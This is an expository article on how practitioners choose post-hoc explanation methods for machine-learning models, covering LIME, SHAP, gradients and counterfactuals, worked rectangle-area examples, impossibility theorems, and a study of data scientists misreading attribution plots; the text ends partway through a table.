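# Choosing an explanation method for a machine-learning model: whether it can be automated, and why practitioners pick explanations they cannot interpret

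## Post-hoc explanation methods and the decisions involved in choosing one

A post-hoc explanation method is a procedure for describing how an already trained machine-learning model reached its outputs. Lenders, clinicians and software developers use these methods because many models are too complicated to follow directly. Research on explainable AI (XAI) has produced dozens of methods in about a decade. Two methods often explain the same prediction differently, so anyone who wants an explanation has to choose a method first. Researchers have tried to make that choice easier with written guidance, software that scores and ranks the methods, and, more recently, language models that pick a method based on a user's question.

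The standard example in this literature is a refused loan. A bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts, time in work, and whether they repaid. A learning algorithm searches these records for a calculation that predicts repayment from the other facts. The result is a trained model, a fixed calculation that takes a new applicant's details (the features) and outputs a number, such as an estimated chance of default. The bank refuses the loan if the estimated chance of default is above some threshold. This process does not guarantee that a loan officer can follow the calculation.

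Sometimes a loan officer can see the reason for a decision in the model itself. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes an applicant with a credit score of 580, an income of $28,000 and six years in work. (The case is an illustration, not bank data, and GPT-4, a language model, generated the explanations in it.) In one version, the bank uses a small decision tree that refuses anyone with a credit score under 600. At 600 or above, it approves applicants who earn more than $40,000, while those who earn less also need at least two years of employment. The tree refused this applicant because of her credit score, without considering her income or her six years of work. She would have got the loan with 20 more points on her score.

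A glass-box model, like this tree, is simple enough in form that people can read its structure directly. Linear regressions with few terms are also glass-box models, as are generalized additive models (GAMs), whose prediction is a sum of separate curves, one for each input feature. With a GAM, the bank could print the income curve on its own and read off how much any given income adds to or subtracts from the score. Such models can still become too large to read. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a person can no longer work through a system of rules once it has too many. They also make explainability depend on the audience. For example, a customer may need a chart to understand a regression that a statistician reads at a glance.

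A single prediction from a neural network can involve millions of multiplications, and according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book on interpretable machine learning, people have no chance of following the path from input to output. The network is therefore a black box even to a bank that has all of the network's parameters on its own computers.

Most post-hoc methods don't examine a model's internals. They alter some data, record what the model returns for the altered versions, and summarize the results. This summary is separate from the model and can describe it wrongly. A decision tree avoids this problem because the model is its own explanation. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), argues for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes wherever the stakes are high. Moshkovitz,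 Srinivas and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), which Rudin co-wrote, also prefer glass-box models where they are feasible, but concede that many modern models, including language models, have no known glass-box form. For those models, post-hoc methods are often the only option. The distinction between glass-box and black-box models is less sharp than the names suggest, since even the coefficients of a logistic regression need some conversion before they mean much to a reader.

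### Kinds of explanation and the questions behind them

Suppose now that the bank uses a neural network, that the same applicant gets the same refusal, and that she asks why.

She might receive a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. In the black-box version of the case by Bello and colleagues, her credit score contributes −0.35, her income −0.25, her existing debt of $10,000 −0.15 and her length of employment +0.10. LIME and SHAP are common methods of this kind. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, collects the black box's output for each, fits a simple linear model to those outputs and reports its coefficients. SHAP is a family of methods that attribute a prediction to features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors.

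A feature's contribution is always relative to a baseline, which is a reference input or an average, and a contribution of −0.25 for income means little to someone who does not know the baseline. US credit law, for example, requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares two ways of finding these reasons that the official guidance suggests. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. If she earns about as much as people who only just passed but far less than the average applicant, her income could be missing from the first list of reasons and at the top of the second.

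A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their example is roughly that the bank refused you a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. A decision usually has several correct counterfactual explanations. Rudin imagines an applicant who could have qualified either by cutting her debt and saving more or by taking a job that paid $500 more a week, and somebody has to decide which of these she is told about. "Counterfactual" has another meaning in the study of causation, so *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses "contrastive" for the kind of explanation described here.

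Example-based explanations use cases to explain a prediction. The applicant might see a typical refused customer, with a credit score of 550, an income of $25,000 and five years in work, and learn that the model places her near people like that. Loan officers can also use examples. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe an officer who checks a recommendation by looking up similar applicants and what happened to them. The boundary of this category is partly a matter of convention. Arya and colleagues classify counterfactuals as feature-based explanations, while *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classifies them as example-based.

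Someone who would rather have a rule can train a surrogate model, a second, simpler model that imitates the black box's outputs. For example, a small decision tree could stand in for the bank's network. The tree shows a simple procedure that behaves about the same as the network, so it is a good explanation only if it imitates the network closely. LIME also builds a surrogate, but it only has to be accurate for applications similar to the one being explained. Other methods look for a single if-then rule that is enough to produce the output almost regardless of the remaining features, for instance that a credit score under 600 nearly always leads to refusal.

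All of these can serve as local explanations, which concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Examples are a curve of the average prediction at each level of income, or a ranking of features by how much shuffling each one's values among the applicants worsens the predictions. A bank executive who wants to know whether the model generally relies on sensible factors needs a global explanation. It may not help the refused applicant, because a network that relies on income for most people can still have rejected her because of her credit score.

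### Five decisions

Whoever has to explain the refusal makes five decisions, knowingly or otherwise:

1. Which methods can run on this model and this data?
2. Which question does the user want answered?
3. Which method should it be, and with which settings?
4. How can anyone check that the result is faithful to the model?
5. How should the user read it?

Automation may work for some of these decisions but not others. A program can largely look up whether a method runs on a given model, and it can try out thousands of settings. But neither the model nor the data shows what the applicant wants to know, so the software has to get that from her or guess. She also interprets the explanation only after the software has finished.

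The choice of method is limited by the user's access to the model and the form of the data. Some methods require only the ability to submit an application and get a prediction back. Others, as Arya and colleagues note, require access to the model's internals, such as the measure of error it was trained to reduce. A bank that rents its model from a vendor may have access only to the predictions. The form of the data matters because, for example, a method that blurs patches of a photograph cannot be used on a table of incomes and debts.

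*Which question.* The applicant, the loan officer and the executive want different things from the same model, and even the applicant has more than one question. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) separates two: why did the bank refuse her, and what can she do to get the loan next time? "Your credit score was too low" answers the first but gives little help with the second. Barocas and colleagues find no natural way to choose between principal reasons and counterfactuals, and they add that people seldom notice they are choosing. Principal reasons are the factors that counted most heavily against her, while a counterfactual describes the smallest change that would have got her the loan, which may be a change in income that leaves a very poor credit score unmentioned. Researchers have compiled banks of questions like the applicant's for designers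 to use.

The law sometimes settles part of this choice by fixing the question an explanation must answer. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that American lenders must still state accurate principal reasons for their credit decisions, although the regulator withdrew its 2022 circulars on complex algorithms in 2025. No single method for finding those reasons is compulsory, so the lender still has to choose one.

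*Which method and settings.* A bank that has settled on feature attribution must pick LIME, SHAP or another method, and then choose its hyperparameters, the settings that the method itself does not determine. For LIME these include the number of altered copies and how far the copies may stray from the real application. The baseline is also a setting, and common choices include an input of all zeros, the population average and draws from the training data (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). For a loan, the all-zero baseline would be a person with no income, no debts and no credit score, which is an odd comparison for any applicant. Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature attribution depends on such assumptions and that whoever publishes one should report them. Counterfactuals also require settings, because finding the "smallest" change means first deciding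 how many dollars of income count as much as a month of employment.

Software usually comes with default values, so a user can get through this decision without learning that it existed.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. The basic check for a counterfactual is to run the changed application through the model and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Attributions are harder to check because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, a list of contributions can be read in several ways, each of which needs a different test. One reader may take it as a forecast of how the score will move when each feature changes, another as a ranking of the features, and another as a way of picking out the top two or three.

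In practice, much of the checking is done with evaluation metrics, formulas that score an explanation for one property, such as faithfulness, stability or brevity, without asking a person. Even two reasonable metrics for faithfulness can conflict. Suppose the network would refuse this applicant for her credit score alone or for her debt alone, and the explanation names only the credit score. One metric tests whether replacing her credit score with a good one changes the decision. It doesn't, because of her debt, so the explanation scores poorly. Another metric tests whether the refusal stands when her credit score is kept and everything else is replaced with harmless values. It does, so the same explanation scores highly.

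Faithfulness is also not enough, because an explanation can be correct but too coarse to be useful, as Moshkovitz and colleagues observe. Finding out whether it helps requires an application-grounded evaluation, which tests the explanation with real users doing the real task. Here, those users would be loan officers working through applications or refused customers working out what to do next.

*How to read it.* An explanation can pass every check and still mislead the person who gets it. In the dialogue that GPT-4 wrote for Bello and colleagues, the applicant sees her attributions, asks what a higher income would do, and is told that income's contribution might move close to zero at around $50,000. None of the four attributions supports that figure. Checking it requires running the model again with the new income, which the reply includes an offer to do. An attribution divides up the prediction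 that the model made. It doesn't predict the result for other applicants or for the same applicant with a higher salary, and it doesn't measure cause and effect in the world. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

Counterfactuals are easy to misread in a different way, because a changed feature looks like advice. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who learns that a higher income would have got him the loan. He finds a better-paid job, but this resets his length of employment, which the model also uses, so he may well be refused again. If he had waited for a raise in his old job, a smaller increase might have been enough, because his length of employment would have grown too. The income he needs may also change if the bank retrains the model before he applies again.

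## Why methods give different answers about the same prediction

Two attribution methods can rank the same applicant's features in opposite orders, even though neither contains a mistake, because they compute different quantities. Software tends to label all of these quantities "importance". The differences are easiest to see on a model small enough to work out by hand.

A model that multiplies its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂, predicts 6 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The inputs could be the width and height of a rectangle, and the output its area. How much did the width and the height each contribute to the area?

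### Five methods on one prediction

A gradient method computes how fast the output changes as each feature changes while the others stay fixed. When the output is a rectangle's width times its height, the slope for each feature equals the value of the other, so the gradient at width 2 and height 3 is (3, 2). Making the rectangle 0.1 wider adds 0.3 to its area, while making it 0.1 taller adds only 0.2, so width ranks first. The method needs a model with useful slopes, such as a neural network. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradients at many randomly shifted copies of the input, and it also returns (3, 2) here.

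From its altered copies z of the input and the model's outputs f(z), LIME finds the linear model g with the smallest weighted error:

minimize Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. A common choice is exp(−D/σ²), where D is the distance and σ, the bandwidth, sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Suppose the copies move each side of the rectangle up or down by 1. The four new areas are 12 at (3, 4), 6 at (3, 2), 4 at (1, 4) and 2 at (1, 2), all with equal weight. The two wide rectangles average 9 and the two narrow ones 3, a difference of 6 over two units of width, so the coefficient for width is 3. The tall ones average 8 and the short ones 4, so the coefficient for height is 2. LIME's coefficients match the gradient. Changing the sides by a and b changes the area by 3a + 2b + ab, and the last term doesn't affect either coefficient if a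 and b are independent and average zero.

Another version of LIME switches each feature between its actual value and zero. The area is 6 when both features keep their actual values and 0 in the other three cases, and an equally weighted fit with an intercept gives both features a coefficient of 3. *Regional Explanations* (2026) shows that a slight change to the bandwidth can also change LIME's coefficients a great deal. It points out that users don't know the true local importance, so they have nothing to compare the coefficients with when they choose a bandwidth.

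Occlusion replaces one feature with its baseline value and reports the drop in output:

f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Replacing either side with a baseline of zero reduces the area from 6 to 0, so occlusion assigns 6 to width and 6 to height, a total of twice the area. With a baseline of 1, it assigns 6 − 3 = 3 to width and 6 − 2 = 4 to height.

The Shapley value avoids this double counting. It starts with every feature at the baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which this could happen. Write v(S) for the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. With n features, the value for feature i is

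φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features, both shares are ½.

For a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 0 until both features are in, and then it is 6:

φ₁ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 3
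φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 0) = 3

For a baseline of (1, 1), the output is 1 at the start, 2 with only the width in, 3 with only the height in, and 6 with both:

φ₁ = ½(2 − 1) + ½(6 − 3) = 2
φ₂ = ½(3 − 1) + ½(6 − 2) = 3

Now the height ranks first, the reverse of the gradient's ranking. The two values add up to 5, the difference in area between this rectangle and a unit square. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe such values as explaining why the output is f(x) rather than f(r), for a reference input r. This rectangle is 2 taller than a unit square but only 1 wider, so it makes sense for the height to get more credit.

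Integrated gradients, a method for models with slopes, moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the line from b to x)

From (1, 1) to (2, 3), the slope for width rises steadily from 1 to 3. Its average of 2, multiplied by the width's increase of 1, gives 2. The slope for height rises from 1 to 2, and its average of 1.5, multiplied by the height's increase of 2, gives 3. From (0, 0), the same calculation gives (3, 3). Integrated gradients match the Shapley values in both cases only because the function is so simple. For x₁² · x₂ at the same point, with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values split the output of 12 into (6, 6) and integrated gradients split it into (8, 4).

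| Method | Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Question the numbers fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 3 | 2 | Which feature moves the output faster from here? |
| LIME, small independent changes | none | 3 | 2 | Which linear rule best predicts the outputs nearby? |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | How much output disappears if this feature alone goes to zero? |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | How much output disappears if this feature alone goes back to 1? |
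| Shapley values, integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | How should the features share the rise from 0 to 6? |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | How should the features share the rise from 1 to 6? |

If the refused applicant from the loan example can make one small improvement before she reapplies, she needs the slope for each input, which is the rate at which her score changes as that input changes. To learn why her score is lower than a typical customer's, she needs a method that divides the difference between the two scores among the inputs.

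*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) sorted age into bins and compared how far each prediction moved with how far the attribution for age moved. The correlation was between 0.42 and 0.76 for SHAP but only about 0.10 for LIME. SHAP's contributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so a shift in the prediction has to change at least one feature's contribution, whereas LIME's linear model can change its intercept instead. This may explain the gap, but LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from run to run, and that much noise could hide a real effect.

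### Interactions and correlated features

The numbers for the baseline (1, 1) come from the same three pieces, added to a unit square. Widening the square by 1 adds a strip of area 1, and making it taller by 2 adds a strip of area 2. The remaining corner, 1 wide and 2 high, appears only when both sides grow, and its area of 2 is the interaction between the features. Occlusion counts the whole corner for each feature (1 + 2 and 2 + 2), while the Shapley value gives each feature half of it (1 + 1 and 2 + 1). A method that only changed each feature alone from the baseline would leave out the corner and give (1, 2).

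Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, generalize this decomposition to many local and global methods. They find that the methods differ mainly in how much of the interactions they assign to each feature and how far they take the distribution of the data into account. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions where methods agree, starts from the same two sources of disagreement.

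Splitting interactions equally can give odd results. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. All the credit then comes from the interaction between features, so every feature gets f(x)/d whether its own value is large or tiny.

When the baseline is an average over many rows, as it usually is for SHAP, the explanation depends on the distribution of the data and on the rule for filling in absent features. An *interventional* rule draws them from the data without regard to the features already present. A *conditional* rule draws only values that are likely given those features. Suppose widths and heights are normally distributed, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The average area is then 1.5. For the 2-by-3 rectangle, the interventional rule gives Shapley values of 1.75 for width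 and 2.75 for height, while the conditional rule gives 0.75 and 3.75. The conditional rule attributes more to height because a height of 3 implies an expected width of 2, so learning the actual width afterwards doesn't change the expected area.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22. The conditional rule can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use if that feature is correlated with one it does use. An auditor looking for a proxy for race might want this, but a developer checking which features the model uses would not. The conditional rule also makes the values depend on which features are listed. Adding an exact copy of one column can change the Shapley values of the other columns even though the predictions stay the same. The interventional rule avoids crediting unused features, but it tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as an applicant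 whose income and debt have changed while her debt-to-income ratio has stayed the same. The training data contains no such people, yet the model's outputs for them affect the explanation. Other researchers have exploited this to build models that discriminate against real applicants but look fair in SHAP's output.

Users may not know which rule they are getting. Kumar and colleagues say that KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, is defined using the conditional rule, but that its algorithm assumes features are independent and so computes something close to the interventional version.

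Correlated features cause a further problem when a bank retrains its model. If monthly salary and annual income carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely on salary and another, equally accurate, on income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Its remedy is to combine attributions across several models. This gives the bank a more stable ranking, but the ranking no longer describes only the model that refused the applicant.

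Sarpong and Commey sort the hidden choices behind attribution methods into five types: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and, for methods that pass contributions back through a network, the quantity each layer must preserve. They argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct before deciding which properties an attribution should have.

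### Attribution as local approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods are versions of one procedure. Each replaces the black box f with a linear model g that imitates it around the input x₀:

g* = the g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ), with ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random change to the input, and Z, the neighbourhood, determines which changes occur and how often. The loss function ℓ measures how badly g imitates f on the changed input. The eight methods differ only in Z and ℓ:

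- Adding normally distributed noise and comparing outputs gives C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. Comparing slopes instead of outputs gives SmoothGrad, and shrinking the noise towards zero gives the plain gradient.
- Multiplying the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 and comparing slopes gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. Keeping the factor close to 1 gives a method called gradient × input.
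- Switching features on and off and comparing outputs gives LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, depending on how much each on-off combination counts.

KernelSHAP weights each combination of features in proportion to (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where n is the number of features, k is the number switched on, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight becomes infinite when all or none of the features are on, so the linear model must be exact in those two cases. For the rectangle with a baseline of zero, the two contributions must add up to 6, while each feature on its own should predict an area of 0. The closest fit is 3 each, the same as the Shapley result.

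This view leads to what Han and colleagues call a "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose the linear model with the smallest worst-case error over the possible inputs is still off by d at some input. Then any explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood. For example, the gradient at (2, 3) corresponds to the linear model 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6. This model is exact at (2, 3) and close at (3, 4), where it predicts 11 instead of 12, but it gives a rectangle with no width and no height an area of −6. A linear model fitted near (0, 0) would be wrong at (2, 3) instead.

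The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof uses a neighbourhood chosen to include the input where the explanation is most wrong, and that input may be nothing like any real applicant. If the black box is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from data on countries, then altered the features that each explanation method ranked as least important. If a ranking is good, altering those features should barely change the prediction. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The best methods depended on how they altered the data, so someone who picks a method by an evaluation metric may get a different answer with a different metric.

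Han and colleagues propose choosing among the methods by a principle they call model recovery: if the black box is a linear model, its explanation should return that model. For example, if a linear credit score gives 2 points for every year in work and an applicant has worked for six years, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 2, the model's coefficient. The other five methods return 12, the coefficient times the input. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first group, or modified versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input, for continuous features, and the on-off methods for features that have only two values. None of the eight methods meets the principle for features with several separate values, such as a count of previous loans, and they suggest designing a new method for these. Within the recommended group, the user still has to pick the neighbourhood.

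But 12 is the number of points the applicant got for her years in work, measured from a baseline of zero, and it isn't a worse answer than 2. Under the principle, 2 is better only on the assumption that an explanation should predict how the output responds to changed inputs. That suits an applicant planning what to do next, but not one who wants her score broken down. Han and colleagues also test only faithfulness, not which explanations people find understandable, and their framework doesn't cover several popular methods for images, including Grad-CAM.

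### The impossibility theorems

The no free lunch theorem allows an explanation to be reliable near the applicant and wrong elsewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular methods have no such guarantee even near the applicant. Their result covers every method that meets two conditions:

- *Completeness:* the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
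- *Linearity:* if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients meet both, and their supporters often present these properties as an advantage.

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees only an attribution and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, for example that the predicted chance of repayment rises with income near this applicant, or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of deciding correctly when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same probability when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among all the models that fit the description. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, and always choosing the first description scores 1 and 0. Either way, the sum is 1. The theorem is that no rule for reading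 a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher sum:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem requires a baseline at least partly outside the applicant's neighbourhood, and a class of models flexible enough that their outputs can change elsewhere while staying the same near the applicant. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough. The theorem does not cover linear models, whose true behaviour an attribution method can recover.

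The proof uses the dependence on the baseline. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs far from the applicant. Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature, where the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the feature gets an attribution of +2. The output peaks at x = 1, so any change in x lowers it, but an applicant with x = 1 might conclude from the positive attribution that raising x would help.

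A feature with an attribution of zero can also still affect the output. If the baseline rectangle is 2 wide and 1 high, the width of the 2-by-3 rectangle gets a Shapley value of zero because it matches the baseline, but each extra unit of width still adds 3 to the area. Users therefore can't rely on these attributions for recourse (working out how to change a decision) or for checking whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

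This theorem limits what a user can infer from either SHAP or integrated gradients, even when the two agree, because both methods meet its two conditions. It does not prove that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of that.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether ordinary trained models cause the same trouble, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they can. First, they prove a result for a family of very simple models, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under a suitable baseline, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the true slope for between a quarter and a half of these models. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tables (including one of credit approvals) and three image collections, and tested whether attributions could predict what happened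 when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tables, but no method did so on the images.

The paper's positive result is that a direct method works once someone has specified the task. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, change the feature and run the model. Suppose the question is whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. Testing n random changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

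1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the effect to detect (0.01), δ the size of the change (0.05), and L the limit on the rate of change (1). Five runs give a probability of about 92%. The cost rises steeply when features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate over 90%. A bank that owns its model could probably afford this, while one that pays a vendor for each prediction might not.

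### Extensions and replies

Researchers have since extended the negative results to methods the theorem doesn't cover. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models the black box could be, given its prediction for one input. They call an explanation informative if the models it doesn't rule out form a less complex class than the original set. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a class of functions can fit random noise. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals aren't informative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP isn't informative when the model could be any decision tree.

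Explanations can become more informative under certain assumptions about the model. Gradients become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small, counterfactuals if there is a limit on how fast its output can change, and SHAP if the model is a shallow tree. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties, or vouch for an explanation over a whole region around the input. Their standard is demanding because it concerns knowledge of the model in general. An applicant who learns that $5,000 more income would have got her the loan has learned something true and useful, even if it reveals nothing about other applicants.

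Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if an attribution is complete and linear and gives nothing to features that have no effect, it equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose size depends on the model's curvature. For the rectangle and the baseline (1, 1), the gradient term is (3 · 1, 2 · 2) = (3, 4), and adding the remainder of (−1, −1) gives the Shapley values of (2, 3). The remainder is zero for a linear model, so all such methods give the same answer. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive and propose building attributions from very simple functions instead, keeping only linearity. Methods built this way need not meet the conditions of the impossibility theorem, although that alone doesn't make them reliable.

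The link with curvature also suggests that changing the model can make methods agree. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained networks to make the gradient and integrated gradients agree. This also made other pairs of methods agree more, with some loss of accuracy. They reason that the training may push the network towards a linear model.

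### What a selector can work out from the model and the data

A selector is a program that chooses an explanation method using only the model and the data. Two people might use one on the 2-by-3 rectangle. One wants to know which side to extend slightly for the most extra area, and the right answer is (3, 2). The other wants to know why the rectangle is larger than a unit square, and a reasonable answer is (2, 3). The selector has the same information in both cases, so it will choose the same method, and at least one of them will get numbers that don't fit the question, even with more data or a longer search.

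The selector can still rule out gradients for a decision tree, or continuous noise for yes-or-no features. It can also test how close to linear the model is around the applicant. If the model is nearly linear there, methods that measure from the same baseline will nearly agree, though slopes and contributions will be on different scales. Han and colleagues show that if someone specifies the neighbourhood and the loss function, the best linear explanation can be calculated.

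The results of Bilodeau and colleagues also cast doubt on whether the selector should always choose an attribution method. When the applicant asks whether $5,000 more income would change the decision, the program can change her income and run the model again. This requires knowing which feature she has in mind, how far she could change it and what result she hopes for.

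## How data scientists and researchers misread feature attributions

Data scientists can misread attributions even when the attributions fit their question. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists use two explanation tools, then surveyed a larger group. Hardly anyone could say exactly what the numbers on the plots meant, yet most were willing to deploy the model. Later studies support some of these findings and complicate others. Researchers make a related mistake in published papers when they treat a model's attributions as facts about customers or patients.

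### Six problems in a census model

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about the problems they face when building models. They then built six of these problems into a task for 11 data scientists. The task used data from the 1994 US census, and the models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants worked with a GAM from the InterpretML package, which plots the model's own curves. The other five used the SHAP package to explain a black box made of many small decision trees. The two models were about equally accurate, and each participant got a printed tutorial on their tool.

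| Problem | What the participants faced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 10% of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" appeared as separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns held the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in four uneven bins | 3 of 11 |
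| Changes over time | A question asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question asked for improvements to the model based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Even this overstates their performance, because an experienced data scientist can answer the last two questions without understanding the plots. Each of the 11 participants could have noticed four faults in the data, and together they made 11 of the 44 possible detections. The scoring was also generous, because any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing counted as noticing the problem. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and how reasonable the explanations were at 5.0.

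The replaced ages caused a spike in the predictions at 38. One GAM user saw it, couldn't explain it, and decided it made sense because the plot showed it so clearly. A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found they matched the SHAP plot for age, and concluded "All's good!" But the averages and the plot came from the same faulty data, so they were bound to match.

Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular, including one who admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values. Two others stopped trusting their tool and made little use of it. One of them asked whether calipers were needed to read SHAP's force plot, which packs all the contributions to a prediction into a single band.

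### The survey of 197 data scientists

The survey used the same data, models and tools as the observed sessions. Kaur and colleagues advertised it within the company and on social media, admitted only people with some experience of machine learning, and kept 197 of 253 responses after removing gibberish and copied answers. They registered their main comparisons before analysing anything. Participants couldn't explore the data themselves, but they saw the results of commands that people in the sessions had run.

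Each participant saw either GAM or SHAP plots, which were either real or scrambled, making four groups of about 50. For the scrambled plots, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names so that the least influential features appeared most important, and vice versa.

Four multiple-choice questions tested whether people could read the plots, for example by asking which feature ranked third. GAM users answered more accurately than SHAP users, felt more confident that they understood the plots, and reported less mental effort. All three differences appeared with both real and scrambled plots. The two groups looked at different models, and the two packages draw their plots differently, so these results don't prove that glass-box models are easier to understand. The design of SHAP's plots may explain part of the differences.

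Scrambling the explanations had no effect on the accuracy of participants' answers. This is unsurprising, because people can find the third name on a list even when the list makes no sense. More troublingly, participants found the scrambled explanations about as reasonable as the real ones. They hadn't ignored the content altogether, since they had less confidence in the underlying model when its plots were scrambled, and the GAM users were more sceptical. But few people in any group voiced a suspicion, and scrambling made no significant difference to their willingness to deploy the model. Only 18.3% of all participants gave the model a low rating for deployment, and another 14.2% were neutral.

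Part of the reason may be that almost any census feature sounds relevant to income. One participant reasoned from scrambled SHAP plots that a person who is white, married, college-educated and employed full-time would naturally have a high income. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork at a company where managers judged a model useful because its main features matched their business intuition. When some of the other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models don't use data the way people do. People at the company could take familiar features as support for the model and explain odd ones away, so no ranking of features could have counted against it.

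The participants who gave low ratings were more likely to use the plots as the designers intended. One wanted to know what was going on with the 37- and 38-year-olds, and another objected to a model that relied most heavily on marital status.

Kaur and colleagues also asked people to describe the plots' axes in their own words. One axis of every plot showed a score, labeled "Score" for GAMs and "SHAP value" for SHAP.

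| Description of the score axis | Local explanations | Plots of one feature | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Correct but incomplete | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
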